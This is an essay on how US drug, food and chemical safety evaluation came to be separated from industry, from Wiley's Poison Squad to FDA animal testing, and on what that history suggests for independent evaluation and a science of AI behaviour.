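# How drug, chemical and food evaluation separated from industry, and what this offers a science of AI behaviour

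## What does it mean for evaluation to be separate from developers?

Safety evaluation means finding out what a drug, pesticide, food ingredient or industrial chemical does to people and their surroundings, and using that evidence to decide whether a company may sell it. In 1900 an American manufacturer could sell a new medicine without federal approval. During the twentieth century, legislatures gave much of the responsibility for these decisions to government toxicologists, who study the harmful effects of substances, and to the government physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists who review drugs. None of these specialists answers to the developer, the company that makes the product (called the sponsor in drug law).

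People who want outside checks on artificial intelligence now use these arrangements as a template. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring a regulator's approval for the most capable AI models, cites as successes of this approach the certification of aircraft and the certification of drugs and medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Drug, chemical and food evaluation is an odd model for separating evaluation from developers, because developers still pay for most of the safety studies of drugs, pesticides and food additives, and run them in their own laboratories or through contractors. FDA's public page *Development & Approval Process* says that a company must test a drug before selling it and that FDA's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", yet it also says that the centre's scientists give the drug an "independent and unbiased review". If independence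 required outsiders to do the experiments, very few drugs on the American market would have been independently evaluated. "Independent" must therefore mean something narrower, and to find out what, we have to divide evaluation into its parts.

### Six tasks

Evaluating a product involves six tasks, which different people can hold:

1. Setting the method: choosing which tests the product needs, and the species, doses, length of study and effects to look for.
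2. Paying for the tests.
3. Running them: dosing the animals, treating the patients, recording what happens.
4. Checking the raw data: going behind the company's summary to the individual records, and to the laboratory that made them.
5. Judging the result: working out what the findings imply for the people who will take, eat or breathe the product.
6. Deciding whether the company may sell it, and on what terms.

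Each task lets whoever does it influence the result in a different way. A three-month study in rats cannot reveal a tumour that takes two years to grow, even if the laboratory runs it honestly, so whoever sets the study's length partly determines the result. A company that pays for one study can decline to fund a second. If a laboratory leaves a few sick animals out of its summary, only someone with access to the records will notice.

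Two agencies do most of the official evaluation in the United States. FDA oversees drugs, medical devices, food, cosmetics, biological products such as vaccines, veterinary drugs and tobacco. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees pesticides and industrial chemicals. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency reviews medicines and advises the European Commission, which grants the licence. The European Food Safety Authority gives scientific opinions on food ingredients and the active substances in pesticides, but the Commission and the member states make the decisions. The European Chemicals Agency receives and checks the safety files that companies must submit on industrial chemicals.

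The table shows who performs each task in the United States as of December 2026. "GRAS" stands for "generally recognized as safe", a category of food ingredients exempt from approval before sale.

| Task | New drug | Food additive | GRAS ingredient | Pesticide | New industrial chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the method | FDA sets the standard of proof; company designs the trials | FDA issues guidance; company designs the studies | Company | EPA, through test guidelines | No standard set of tests; EPA chooses its own prediction methods |
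| Paying for tests | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company, where tests exist |
| Running tests | Company or contractor | Company or contractor | Company or contractor, or reliance on published studies | Company or contractor | Often no one; EPA predicts the hazards |
| Checking the data | FDA | FDA | No official check required | EPA | EPA, on whatever data exist |
| Judging the result | FDA | FDA | Company | EPA | EPA |
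| Deciding on sale | FDA | FDA | Company | EPA | EPA |

The company fills almost every cell for paying and running. Lower down it mostly drops out, and officials check, judge and decide.

Pesticide regulation shows how much an agency can control without doing experiments itself. The applicant must show that the product will not cause unreasonable harm, and must supply or cite the studies. But EPA publishes peer-reviewed guidelines on how to conduct them, audits the laboratories, and requires all the raw data so that its own staff can verify the results. Its auditors check compliance with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of legal rules on how laboratories plan, record and archive safety studies. EPA staff also read the published literature. If a published study conflicts with the applicant's, and neither a difference in design nor the greater reliability of one study explains the conflict,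 the agency may require more data from the applicant. Under the federal rules on pesticide data, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), even the full standard set of studies may not be enough.

With drugs, the separate judgement matters most. FDA acknowledges that it and the drug maker may reach different conclusions from the same data, and that members of its own review team may disagree. Because the data alone do not settle the matter, somebody has to weigh an uncertain benefit against an uncertain risk, and a company that has invested years in the drug is poorly placed to do so.

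An agency's independence matters only to the extent that the law gives it work to do on a particular kind of product. GRAS ingredients come under the same agency, but the company may perform all six tasks. *Self-GRAS No More*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that the law generally requires approval before food additives are sold, but excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. Since 1958 manufacturers have been able to reach that conclusion themselves, and according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, they need not tell FDA. In August 2026 HHS announced a proposed rule that would require them to notify FDA, and the public can comment until December 9. *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole*, by the law firm Manatt, notes that companies would still make the initial determination under the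 rule.

An evaluator can be independent and still know very little, as happens with new industrial chemicals in the US. A company that plans to make one must send EPA a notice with the chemical's identity, its expected production and uses, the likely exposure and releases, and any test data the company already has, but it need not run new tests first. According to EPA's *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA* (TSCA is the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on such chemicals), agency staff may therefore have to predict more than 150 attributes of a single substance from its structure, similar chemicals whose effects are known, and professional judgement. EPA can demand new testing when a notice gives too little information, and since June 2016 the law has required it to make an explicit finding on whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable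 risk. Officials do more of the scientific work themselves than they do for drugs, with far less evidence.

Evaluation was therefore only partly separate from developers. Companies still paid for and ran most tests, but they lost much of their control over methods, data checks and final decisions for drugs and pesticides, less for industrial chemicals, and hardly any for GRAS ingredients.

### Some terms

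Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, popularized the term *regulatory science* for research and testing meant to support legal or administrative decisions. *Toxic Tales* (Kirchhelle, 2018), a review of histories of poisons and pollution, links its rapid expansion to the decades after the Second World War, when industry brought many new substances to market and the public in Europe and North America demanded pure food and a clean environment. Scientists and officials had to mediate between industry and the public. *Regulatory toxicology* is the branch of toxicology that sets and applies tests for deciding which products and exposures to permit. *Drug review* is the work of agency physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists who examine a company's evidence for a drug, mainly by reading and critiquing experiments rather than running them.

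Under *approval regulation*, a company may sell a product only after the product has undergone required tests and an official has consented. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a history of drug testing published by Microsoft, itself an AI developer, Benamouzig and Carpenter define it as a minimum of experiments combined with a possible state veto based on the results. This helps explain why companies pay for drug trials. A company earns nothing from a new molecule until the regulator authorises it, and the regulator won't do so without trials. Benamouzig and Carpenter say this requirement sustains a vast worldwide system of experiments. Company funding of drug testing is thus partly a result of state power over companies, and not necessarily a sign that the state is weak.

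An evaluator that is separate from developers can still be captured. *Capture* means that a regulator or evaluator is steered, by law or in practice, towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's. This can happen without bribery, for example when an official comes to see a problem as the companies do.

### A discipline and an agency

Agencies and disciplines both contribute to whatever independence evaluation has from developers. An agency is an office with a budget, a head, and powers to demand data or stop a sale. A legislature creates it and can abolish it with a vote. A discipline such as pharmacology, which a legislature cannot abolish, is a body of people who share methods, train newcomers in them, publish in the same journals, meet in the same societies, and can make a career of the work under more than one employer.

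The drug side of FDA illustrates the difference. According to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, it began in 1902 as a Drug Laboratory inside the Bureau of Chemistry and became the Drug Division in 1908. An Office of Drug Control replaced the division in 1923, and the division returned in 1935. It later became a Division of Medicine, a Bureau of Medicine and a Bureau of Drugs, which merged for a time with the office for biological products in the early 1980s. Through all these reorganisations, the agency kept hiring people with the same few kinds of training. Lyman Kebler, the first director, was a pharmacist and physician who came from the drug company Smith Kline and French, where he was chief chemist. Erwin Nelson, who headed the separate pharmacology office from 1935, was a consultant who kept his university posts, first at Michigan and then at Tulane.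 Theodore Klumpp, who had taught at Yale, took over the Drug Division in 1938, left for the American Medical Association in 1941, and two years later was president of the drug maker Winthrop-Stearns.

Movement between the agency and jobs outside it can make reviewers more or less independent of industry. A reviewer respected by other pharmacologists has a reputation that no company gave and no company can easily take away, and can work elsewhere if the agency becomes intolerable. But a reviewer who hopes to run a drug company has a reason to be agreeable. We can't tell which motive will win just from the existence of a profession.

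The discipline does give officials reasons other experts will accept for rejecting a company's study, such as that the doses were too low, the groups too small or the comparison unfair. Without shared methods, the rejection is one person's opinion against another's, and the company can usually afford to hire more experts. But even with excellent methods, toxicologists cannot make anyone hand over data unless an agency backs them. Training in toxicology also does not make a person neutral, since companies employ toxicologists too. Kirchhelle describes how industrial firms, which had long practice in defending low-dose exposure to lead, often answered attempts to ban substances with counter-science.

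### A science of AI behaviour

A science of AI behaviour would systematically study what AI systems do, under what conditions and with what effects. This discipline is younger than the proposals for an agency might suggest. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), an early statement of it, is a review article by 23 researchers from computer science, economics, biology, psychology and other fields. It proposed studying intelligent machines empirically, much as ethologists study animals, instead of treating them only as engineering. The Nautilus essay *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* makes its institutional demand in the title.

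Rahwan and colleagues borrowed their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who asked four kinds of question about any behaviour. If a driverless car overtakes aggressively, the question about mechanism is which driving policy and sensor readings trigger the manoeuvre. The question about development is how the car came to behave this way, whether through training data, design choices or an update after sale. The question about function is what keeps the behaviour in use; Rahwan and colleagues note that cars that fail to put their own passengers first may sell badly. The question about evolution is what the car inherited, such as software libraries that several manufacturers share. Researchers can ask all four questions about a single machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together. Some studies compare one system across different conditions, and others compare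 many systems in the same condition, for example by feeding identical inputs to several advertising platforms.

Later work applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to agents built on them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) starts its chapter on behaviour with the 2019 proposal. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) contrasts explaining a model's internal workings, using mathematics and ideas from neuroscience, with predicting how an agent will act in context, using the tools of psychology, sociology and economics. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) aims to develop methods and metrics that developers, regulators and the public can use to evaluate AI's behaviour. These three groups want different things from a metric, so researchers who want to serve all of them will have to decide whose questions to answer first.

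Developers' influence matters because most of the scientists who studied AI systems were the ones who had built them, as Rahwan and colleagues observed in 2019. These scientists tend to ask whether a system does what it was designed to do, and they use benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to improve its performance. A benchmark that engineers are trying to score well on may be a poor way to observe what else the system does. Few of the builders had formal training in experimental method, sampling or causal inference. Behavioural scientists had that training but often lacked the expertise to assess the AI.

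Outsiders faced further obstacles. Companies kept source code and training data secret, so in many settings a researcher could observe only a system's inputs and outputs. Probing the system might require a false identity and break the platform's terms of service. A company whose reputation suffered could sue the researcher, and it was unclear whether breaching the terms could also bring criminal penalties. Three of the article's authors worked at Microsoft Research, Facebook AI and Google Brain. Their jobs put them in a position to know about these obstacles, but also show how few places there were to work outside the industry.

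This description predates the public's use of chatbots, and many more behavioural scientists have since joined the field, but it is still relevant to regulation. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme in which the regulator would write the requirements a model must meet before release and the developer would plan the experiments to show that it meets them, much as with drugs. Two of the five major challenges it lists are writing requirements specific and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready, and creating reliable experiments to demonstrate that each requirement is met. A legislature can create the veto by statute, but the experiments have to come from a science. If only developers know how to design them, the regulator will be judging models by methods that the developers chose.

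## Who tested drugs and foods before regulators had their own science?

By the start of the twentieth century, American manufacturers had begun to preserve food with new chemicals, and scientists had no agreed way to find out whether people could safely eat them every day. Harvey Wiley, the physician and chemist who ran the US Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, tested the chemicals by feeding them to volunteers. From 1905 the American Medical Association evaluated drugs and refused to advertise those it rejected in its journal. From the 1920s the makers of leaded petrol paid a university scientist to study whether lead was harming people. Each arrangement produced useful evidence but left the evaluator dependent on someone who controlled the money, publication or the final decision.

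### Wiley's volunteers

Between 1902 and 1907, with the approval of Congress, Wiley's bureau fed preservatives to about sixty men, in teams of twelve. A Washington Post reporter named them the "Poison Squad". Wiley (1908), in *Influence of Preservatives and Other Substances Added to Foods upon Health*, wrote that he wanted healthy men between twenty and thirty, and found them in the civil service, whose entrance examinations already required evidence of good character. They pledged to eat and drink only what the bureau served, and to keep regular hours of work, exercise and sleep. By his count, only three broke the pledge in five years.

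Each trial had three parts. During the "fore period" the men ate ordinary meals until the bureau knew how much food kept each man's weight steady. During the "preservative period", which lasted from twenty to sixty days, they ate the same diet with measured doses of one chemical. The doses then stopped, and in the "after period" the bureau watched whether the men recovered. Chemists analysed the food and the men's urine and faeces throughout, to see how the body handled nitrogen, phosphorus and fat. The bureau could also use these analyses to detect whether a man was eating elsewhere. It tested borax and boric acid, salicylic acid, sulphites, benzoic acid and its salt sodium benzoate, formaldehyde, copper sulphate and potassium nitrate.

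Large doses of boric acid clearly made people ill. On four or five grams a day, most of the men lost their appetite and could not work. On three grams, most kept working but commonly felt the effects. Wiley found it harder to judge half a gram a day, which one team took for fifty days. He decided that this was too much for a normal man to take regularly, though a man could take it for a limited time without much danger. Salicylic acid had the worst reputation of all the preservatives, and Wiley reported that it only partly deserved this, but he still wanted it out of food. For benzoic acid and sodium benzoate, he recorded nausea, headache, weight loss and a few cases of vomiting, and recommended excluding both.

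The main weakness of Wiley's trials was the lack of a control group eating the same meals over the same weeks without the preservative. The Scientific American interview *How a Chemist and His ‘Poison Squad’ Inspired the First Food Safety* credits him with one, but in his own account each man served as his own comparison. In the borax trial that American Heritage describes, six men took boric acid and the other six took borax, so all twelve took a preservative.

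Wiley argued that the preservative must explain any change in health between periods because nothing else had changed. But health can change over several weeks for other reasons. A man who catches influenza in the third week can look as if he has been poisoned, and Wiley conceded that "grippe" might account for some of the illness at one or two grams of borax. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, points out that both the volunteers and the staff knew when the dosing began. A man who knows he is eating a suspected poison may report a headache he would otherwise ignore.

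Wiley also drew conclusions that went well beyond his measurements. He could not examine the men's kidneys, but he predicted that sulphites would sooner or later damage them, perhaps incurably. He also believed that manufacturers used preservatives mainly to cut costs, and cited one who had to charge fifteen to twenty cents more per case for ketchup made without them. When he put coloured and uncoloured butter on the same plate for his volunteers, nine tenths of them were eating the uncoloured butter after four or five months. He took this to refute completely the makers' claim that they coloured butter because customers wanted it, though he had observed only some sixty civil servants eating at the bureau's table.

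His argument about whom the law should protect was stronger. In *The Effect of Preservatives on Metabolism*, Wiley (1905) reasoned that people differ greatly in their resistance, so a trial that finds no harm cannot prove a substance safe. Food law, he wrote, should protect the weakest. We can indeed learn little about infants or people with diseased kidneys from a trial on twelve fit young men. But if illness in the volunteers was enough to reject a preservative and good health was not enough to approve it, no manufacturer could ever have won permission to use one through a feeding trial of this kind, and Wiley had no other test that could meet his standard of proof.

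Food manufacturers complained to President Theodore Roosevelt, and in 1908 the Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson, appointed a Referee Board under Ira Remsen, a chemist and the president of Johns Hopkins University. The other members came from Yale, Columbia, Northwestern and the University of California. According to Scientific American's *The United States Referee Board*, the Secretary would send the board only questions on which leading authorities seriously disagreed, and its answers were meant to be final. The National Association for the Promotion of Public Health's *Food Preservation* (1909), a booklet defending benzoate, reprints the board's questions and conclusions.

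The board ran feeding experiments with sodium benzoate in three cities at once, over about three months. It found no harm at less than half a gram a day. At doses of up to four grams, it found no damage to general health but did find slight changes in some bodily processes, and it did not know what they meant. In March 1909 three cabinet secretaries announced that they would allow benzoate in food if the label stated its presence and amount. The sentence in which they called it "not deleterious or poisonous" did not mention the board's doubt about large doses.

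On benzoate, the board had the better science. Its experiments ran in several places and included small doses, closer to what people would eat. Wiley's twelve benzoate subjects took the chemical for only twenty days, after a five-day baseline period. The booklet quotes E. E. Smith, a professor at Fordham University, who reviewed the bureau's results and concluded that eleven of the twelve had been unwell in some way before, during and after the trial. By his account, the twelfth was also the only one benzoate did not seem to harm. Smith's count may not be impartial, since the booklet was written to defend benzoate, but five days is too short to establish how often a man normally has a headache or an upset stomach.

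The board's verdict has also lasted. American manufacturers may still use sodium benzoate as a GRAS ingredient, generally at up to 0.1 per cent of the food. At that concentration, a person would have to eat half a kilogram of such food a day to reach the board's half gram. Wiley's judgement has held up better on borax and formaldehyde, which American manufacturers may no longer use to preserve food. The board's three months of experiments did not answer his question about lifetime exposure among people less robust than the volunteers.

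Remsen's board was not obviously captured. Its members were academics, and having a second group repeat an important experiment is good scientific practice. Wiley owed the food companies nothing either, but he worked for Wilson, a cabinet secretary who had to listen to them. Wilson chose which of Wiley's findings to send for a second opinion, and could also keep findings from the public. In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, Wiley (1929) recalled that Wilson, leaving for a holiday, told the department's editor not to send the benzoate bulletin to the printer, but the editor misunderstood and sent it. The booklet agrees that the bulletin came out against instructions, but blames the bureau. Wiley also recounts that when a lawsuit challenged Indiana's ban on benzoated food, the state's attorney general travelled to Washington to ask Wilson's permission for the bureau's staff to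 testify.

### The doctors' seal

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 applied to what a maker printed on a medicine's package, not to advertisements elsewhere. After the bureau seized a worthless cancer remedy, a judge ruled in 1910 that the Act did not cover false claims that a drug worked, even on the label. Congress extended the law to such claims in 1912, but officials then had to prove that a claim was fraudulent as well as false, according to FDA's history of its drug centre.

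The American Medical Association (AMA), the national body of the medical profession, set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Simmons (1905), the editor of the association's journal, announced it in *Letter from Chicago*. Formally, the council only advised the journal on which medicines it could advertise. In practice, he wrote, it would judge medicines whether or not their makers wanted to advertise, and list those it approved in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. The AMA also ran a chemical laboratory, which could identify the ingredients of products with secret formulas. The AMA published the laboratory's work and the council's reports in its journal, then reprinted them in *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, which reached at least nine editions. Approved products could eventually carry a seal of acceptance.

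This gave doctors a much-needed judgement on a medicine from someone other than its seller. But the council could not take a bad medicine off the market. It could only embarrass the maker in print and deny it advertising space, and both depended on other journals cooperating. One of the council's first reports dealt with remedies containing acetanilid, a cheap painkiller. More than three months later, few medical journals had mentioned the report, according to *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905).

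The AMA later asked medical journals across the country to refuse advertisements for remedies that the council had not approved. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908), a hostile commentary, called the request "gratuitous and unreasonable" and predicted that few journals would obey. Even sympathetic journals found it hard. The Michigan medical society's journal adopted rules that tied its advertising to the council's verdicts, but *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused it of still taking money for advertisements that broke those rules. These critics sided with the independent press or the medicine makers, but the problem they identified was real, because a journal that enforced the council's decisions gave up income and a rival could pick up the advertisement.

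The AMA had the same problem, because it was judging its own customers. Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* describes how drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's expenses after 1924, under a new editor, Morris Fishbein. The AMA's Committee on Foods also awarded seals. It required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession, and formula became one of the most heavily advertised products in the AMA's journal. This conflict of interest did not necessarily make the AMA lenient, because a seal that doctors trusted made the journal's advertising space more valuable. As long as makers wanted the seal, the AMA had a financial reason to protect its reputation.

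In 1955 the AMA ended the seal. It may have wanted more advertising revenue, since it could now sell space to makers whose drugs the council had not accepted. Ruge, in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*, reports that the AMA took $10.1 million from advertisements in its periodicals in 1963, and calls it the largest publisher of prescription drug advertisements in the world. But income from 1963 doesn't establish the AMA's motive in 1955, and it might have grown under the old rules too, because drug companies were launching and promoting far more products by then. The increase in products would also have made the council's work slower and more expensive. In addition, FDA had required companies to submit evidence of safety for new drugs since the 1938 drug law, so the AMA could reasonably have thought that the government had taken over part of the council's job.

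In 1955 a company still did not have to show FDA that a new drug worked. Advertisements addressed only to doctors were also largely exempt from Federal Trade Commission control if they listed the ingredients with their quantities and contained no false statement of a material fact. Ruge explains that doctors were thought to have the expertise to evaluate the claims themselves. While that exemption was in force, the AMA withdrew one of the main aids doctors had for evaluating them. Congress did not close the gap until 1962.

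A later episode makes the financial explanation more believable. *M.D.s in the Drug Industry's Pocket* (Concerned Rush Students, 1976) describes how the AMA abolished its Council on Drugs in 1972. The council had drafted a handbook that called some very profitable drugs "irrational" and "not recommended". Its former chairman said that the AMA objected to those phrases, wanted drug companies to evaluate the book, and dissolved the council when its members refused. The handbook then appeared without the verdicts. Drug advertising supplied 26 per cent of the AMA's income the following year. The students were campaigning against the industry and the chairman had lost his committee, so neither was impartial. But their account is specific and describes a direct clash between the evaluators and the association's main advertisers. The evidence for 1955 is weaker. Revenue gave the AMA a motive and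 probably made the decision easier, but the income figures cannot establish that it was the reason.

### Leaded petrol

Wiley and the AMA both started from outside the industries they judged, but with leaded petrol, the industry paid for the expertise from the beginning. General Motors discovered in the early 1920s that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. By 1924 workers who made it were dying of lead poisoning, and in 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether its sale should continue. A committee he appointed found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research.

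Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, did much of that research while also serving as medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. In 1930 Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont paid to set up the Kettering Laboratory for him at the university. Sponsors could comment on manuscripts before publication, and much of the laboratory's work for individual companies stayed in confidential reports.

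Kehoe held that the companies would give up leaded petrol if someone showed that it actually endangered the public, but that they should not have to give it up merely because it might. Critics later called this the "show me the data" rule. Under it, sales of a product containing a known poison would continue until somebody else proved harm. For about four decades Kehoe's laboratory was also the leading source of data on lead in the human body, and sceptics had to produce their evidence without his funds or his access to lead workers.

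Kehoe produced a great deal of evidence. His group measured how much lead volunteers took in and excreted, and he concluded that the body could cope with ordinary amounts. He argued that poisoning began only above about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood, and the general public was well below that level. To find out how much lead was natural, he studied villagers in rural Mexico who lived far from motor traffic. They had lead in their bodies too, so he concluded that some lead was normal in everyone. But the villagers' food and cooking pots contained lead, so Kehoe, like Wiley, lacked a comparison group without the exposure.

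Kirchhelle places work of this kind in a wider movement that began in about 1900, when toxicologists and industrial hygienists started to study low doses over long periods and look for a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable exposure. Economic interests strongly affected where they drew that boundary. Kehoe's threshold is an example, because it rested on a baseline that people outside his field had not yet examined.

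Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, examined the assumption that typical lead levels in people were natural. He had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while working out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. He then noticed that surface seawater held far more lead than deep water, which suggested that most of the surface lead had arrived recently. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he used geochemical evidence to estimate how much lead people would carry if nobody mined or burned it. He concluded that Americans carried about a hundred times that amount. Proportionally, their levels were much closer to Kehoe's poisoning threshold than to the levels Patterson thought their bodies had evolved with.

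Kehoe refereed the article for the journal and recommended publication, although he considered Patterson ignorant of biology. His objection was partly fair, since Patterson had no patients and had not shown that ordinary exposure made anyone ill. But Patterson had removed the main reason for assuming that such exposure was harmless. He could do this because his methods and reputation came from geochemistry, where Ethyl had no influence. Eight years later, EPA ordered refiners to begin reducing the lead in petrol.

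### What was missing

The table sets the three arrangements against the six tasks of evaluation.

| Task | Wiley's trials | AMA Council | Kettering Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the method | Wiley's bureau | Council, for its own approval only | Kehoe |
| Paying for tests | Government | AMA for its laboratory, helped by drug advertising | Companies |
| Running tests | Wiley's bureau | AMA laboratory, mainly for composition | Kehoe's staff |
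| Checking the data | Outside scientists, from published bulletins | Council, without power to demand a company's records | No outside body |
| Judging the result | Wiley, then Remsen's board | Council | Kehoe |
| Deciding on sale | Cabinet secretaries | Companies | Companies |

Wiley's bureau came closest to a complete evaluator. It had public money and ran its own tests, but it did not have the final say, which was easier to take away because other scientists did not accept its method. The AMA's council could judge a drug, but it could not make a company test the drug or stop its sale, and the AMA could close the council down. Kehoe's laboratory had money, skill and continuity, but no outsider had the right to see its records. Smith could challenge the benzoate trial's results for each man because the bureau had published them. Patterson could not see Kehoe's confidential reports, so he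 had to start from measurements of seawater and rocks.

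## How did toxicology become a science that outsiders could apply?

American fruit growers sprayed their orchards with lead arsenate to kill insects, and some of it stayed on the fruit. To set a sensible limit on these residues, FDA had to know how much people could swallow every day without harm, and there was no agreed way to find out. In 1935 the agency set up a separate Division of Pharmacology to settle the question. Over the next 25 years the division's staff developed a set of animal tests and published instructions detailed enough for a food manufacturer with no toxicologists to commission the tests. Four of the staff, Edwin Laug, Garth Fitzhugh, Bert Vos and Geoffrey Woodard, recalled this work in FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980).

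### Lead on apples

Hardly any of the division's first scientists were toxicologists. Erwin Nelson, its first head, searched the universities for people with useful skills and hired mostly biochemists, who learned toxicology by doing it. Herbert Calvery, a biochemist, succeeded Nelson but remained acting chief for about two years because somebody thought a physician should hold the post. The pay was poor, even for Vos, who had both a doctorate and a medical degree. He started in 1939 on $3,200 a year and got his first rise, of $100, after 23 months.

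The division's staff planned to feed rats small amounts of lead and arsenic every day for most of their lives. Laug kept his rats in glass cages, because the zinc on galvanised cages contained lead. But FDA had seized apples that carried too much residue, and the grower complained to his congressman. Congress then forbade the agency to spend money on studying the toxicity of lead and arsenic. By Laug's account, the work stopped on 30 June 1937, with the two-year rat experiments about half finished. Congress gave the problem to the National Institute of Health, whose toxicologists, according to Woodard, thought the residues were less dangerous than the division did. During the war the division studied the insecticide DDT with Army money, because it feared that using its own would break the spirit of the ban.

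Laug and Calvery had no obligations to the growers. But the growers could go to Congress, which paid for the research, so they did not need to influence the researchers. The staff kept their skills, however, and urgently needed them within months.

### The elixir

Doctors had been successfully treating streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes how the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped it as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

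Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. More than a hundred people in fifteen states died in September and October, many of them children with sore throats. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the number of people poisoned at 105. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal experiments would have confirmed it, but the law did not require Massengill to read the journals or do the experiments.

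The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison. FDA then sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who worked with state and local officials to recover more than 234 of the 240 gallons. FDA could seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", FDA would have had no charge to bring. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe.

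The deaths had shown that diethylene glycol could kill, but Laug found nothing in the literature on how poisonous it was compared with other solvents.

### The dose that kills half

As Laug remembered it, toxicologists at the time gave two rats a dose of poison, and if one died and the other lived, they took that dose as the lethal one. This didn't work because animals vary so much that a different pair of rats could easily give a different answer.

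The division used the LD50, or median lethal dose, instead. To find it, an experimenter divides similar animals into several groups, gives each group a larger single dose than the one before, and counts the deaths after a fixed time. Suppose that 2 grams per kilogram of body weight kills none of ten rats, 4 grams kills two, 8 grams kills five, 16 grams kills eight and 32 grams kills all ten. A graph of deaths against dose is a rising curve that reaches half the rats at 8 grams, so the LD50 is 8 grams per kilogram. Experimenters use the middle of the curve because they can locate it with relatively few animals, whereas they would need hundreds to find the dose that kills one rat in a hundred. The slope of the curve also matters, because two chemicals may share an LD50 of 8 grams, yet one may kill no rats at 4 grams while the other still kills some at 1 gram.

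Calvery got statistical help from Chester Bliss, an entomologist who had studied in England with Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. Entomologists already compared insecticides by the proportion of insects they killed. Laug, Calvery and two colleagues published their comparison of glycols in 1939. Laug later used the same approach in reverse to measure DDT in poisoned animals. He put an extract of the animal's fat in a flask with a hundred houseflies and worked out from the proportion that died how much DDT the fat had contained.

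Coles (2021), in *Emergence of a techno-legal specialty*, credits the LD50 to J. W. Trevan of the Wellcome laboratories in Britain, who proposed it in 1927 to standardise drugs whose strength varied between batches. Trevan wanted fifty to a hundred animals for each measurement. Woodard mistakenly believed that the glycol paper contained the first published LD50. The FDA staff used the LD50 routinely to compare poisons, and measured it in several species when most experimenters used whichever animal they had to hand.

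The LD50 does not measure the effect of a small dose taken every day for years. Bernard Oser, who ran a commercial testing laboratory in New York, recalled in FDA's *Oral History Interview with Bernard L. Oser, Ph.D* (1988) that when manufacturers began calling him after the 1938 law, they thought toxicology meant only an LD50. He said many food ingredients had undergone little other testing.

### Two years of rats

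Fitzhugh ran the division's long-term experiments from the late 1930s. In a chronic feeding study, he mixed the chemical into the animals' food at several strengths and fed it to them for two years, which is most of a rat's life. Some of the division's dogs stayed on a diet for seven years. One group ate the same food without the chemical, which gave him the comparison that Wiley and Kehoe had lacked. At the end, a pathologist examined the animals' organs. When Fitzhugh fed glycols to rats this way, some developed stones and tumours, which no single-dose experiment would have revealed.

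The results of an animal study depend heavily on details that their readers never see. Oser thought a laboratory should breed its own rats so that it could spread the brothers from each litter across the different doses. Otherwise a difference between families might look like an effect of the chemical. He also wanted to know exactly what was in the feed. When he asked a large manufacturer whether farmers had used pesticides on the ingredients, he learned that they had, but not which ones.

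Experimenters choose a top dose that they hope will do some harm, because the damage shows which organs to watch at lower doses. The most important result for a regulator is the NOAEL, the highest dose at which the experimenters saw no harmful effect. Toxicologists originally called it the "no effect level". Oser claimed credit for adding "adverse" and later "observed", on the grounds that nobody can look for everything. To apply those two words, somebody has to decide whether a change such as a slightly enlarged liver is harmful or merely an adaptation, and whether the experiment would have revealed harm if it existed.

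Aramite, a pesticide that Oser's laboratory tested for a rubber company, shows how much can depend on such decisions. One of the twenty animals on the lowest dose had an overgrowth of liver cells, which might have been an early step towards cancer, and FDA would not accept that dose as harmless. But if Aramite had not caused the overgrowth, a case was just as likely to appear in an untreated group of the same size, so statistics could not settle the matter. An outside panel sided with the company and allowed one part per million on apples and pears, but recommended further experiments. Two and a half years later, the rats and mice on the lowest dose had no growths. Dogs on the highest dose, however, had developed a worse response, and earlier, and some died after nine months. These results ended Aramite's use. FDA had been right to worry, although its initial evidence was very limited.

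### From a rat's dose to a person's limit

A dose that is harmless in rats may still harm people, so the division asked for a hundredfold margin between that dose and the amount in human food. Fitzhugh and Arnold Lehman, who headed the division after Calvery's death, set out the rule in a short article in 1954. Toxicologists usually explain it as two factors of ten, one because people may be ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and the other because some people may be ten times as sensitive as others.

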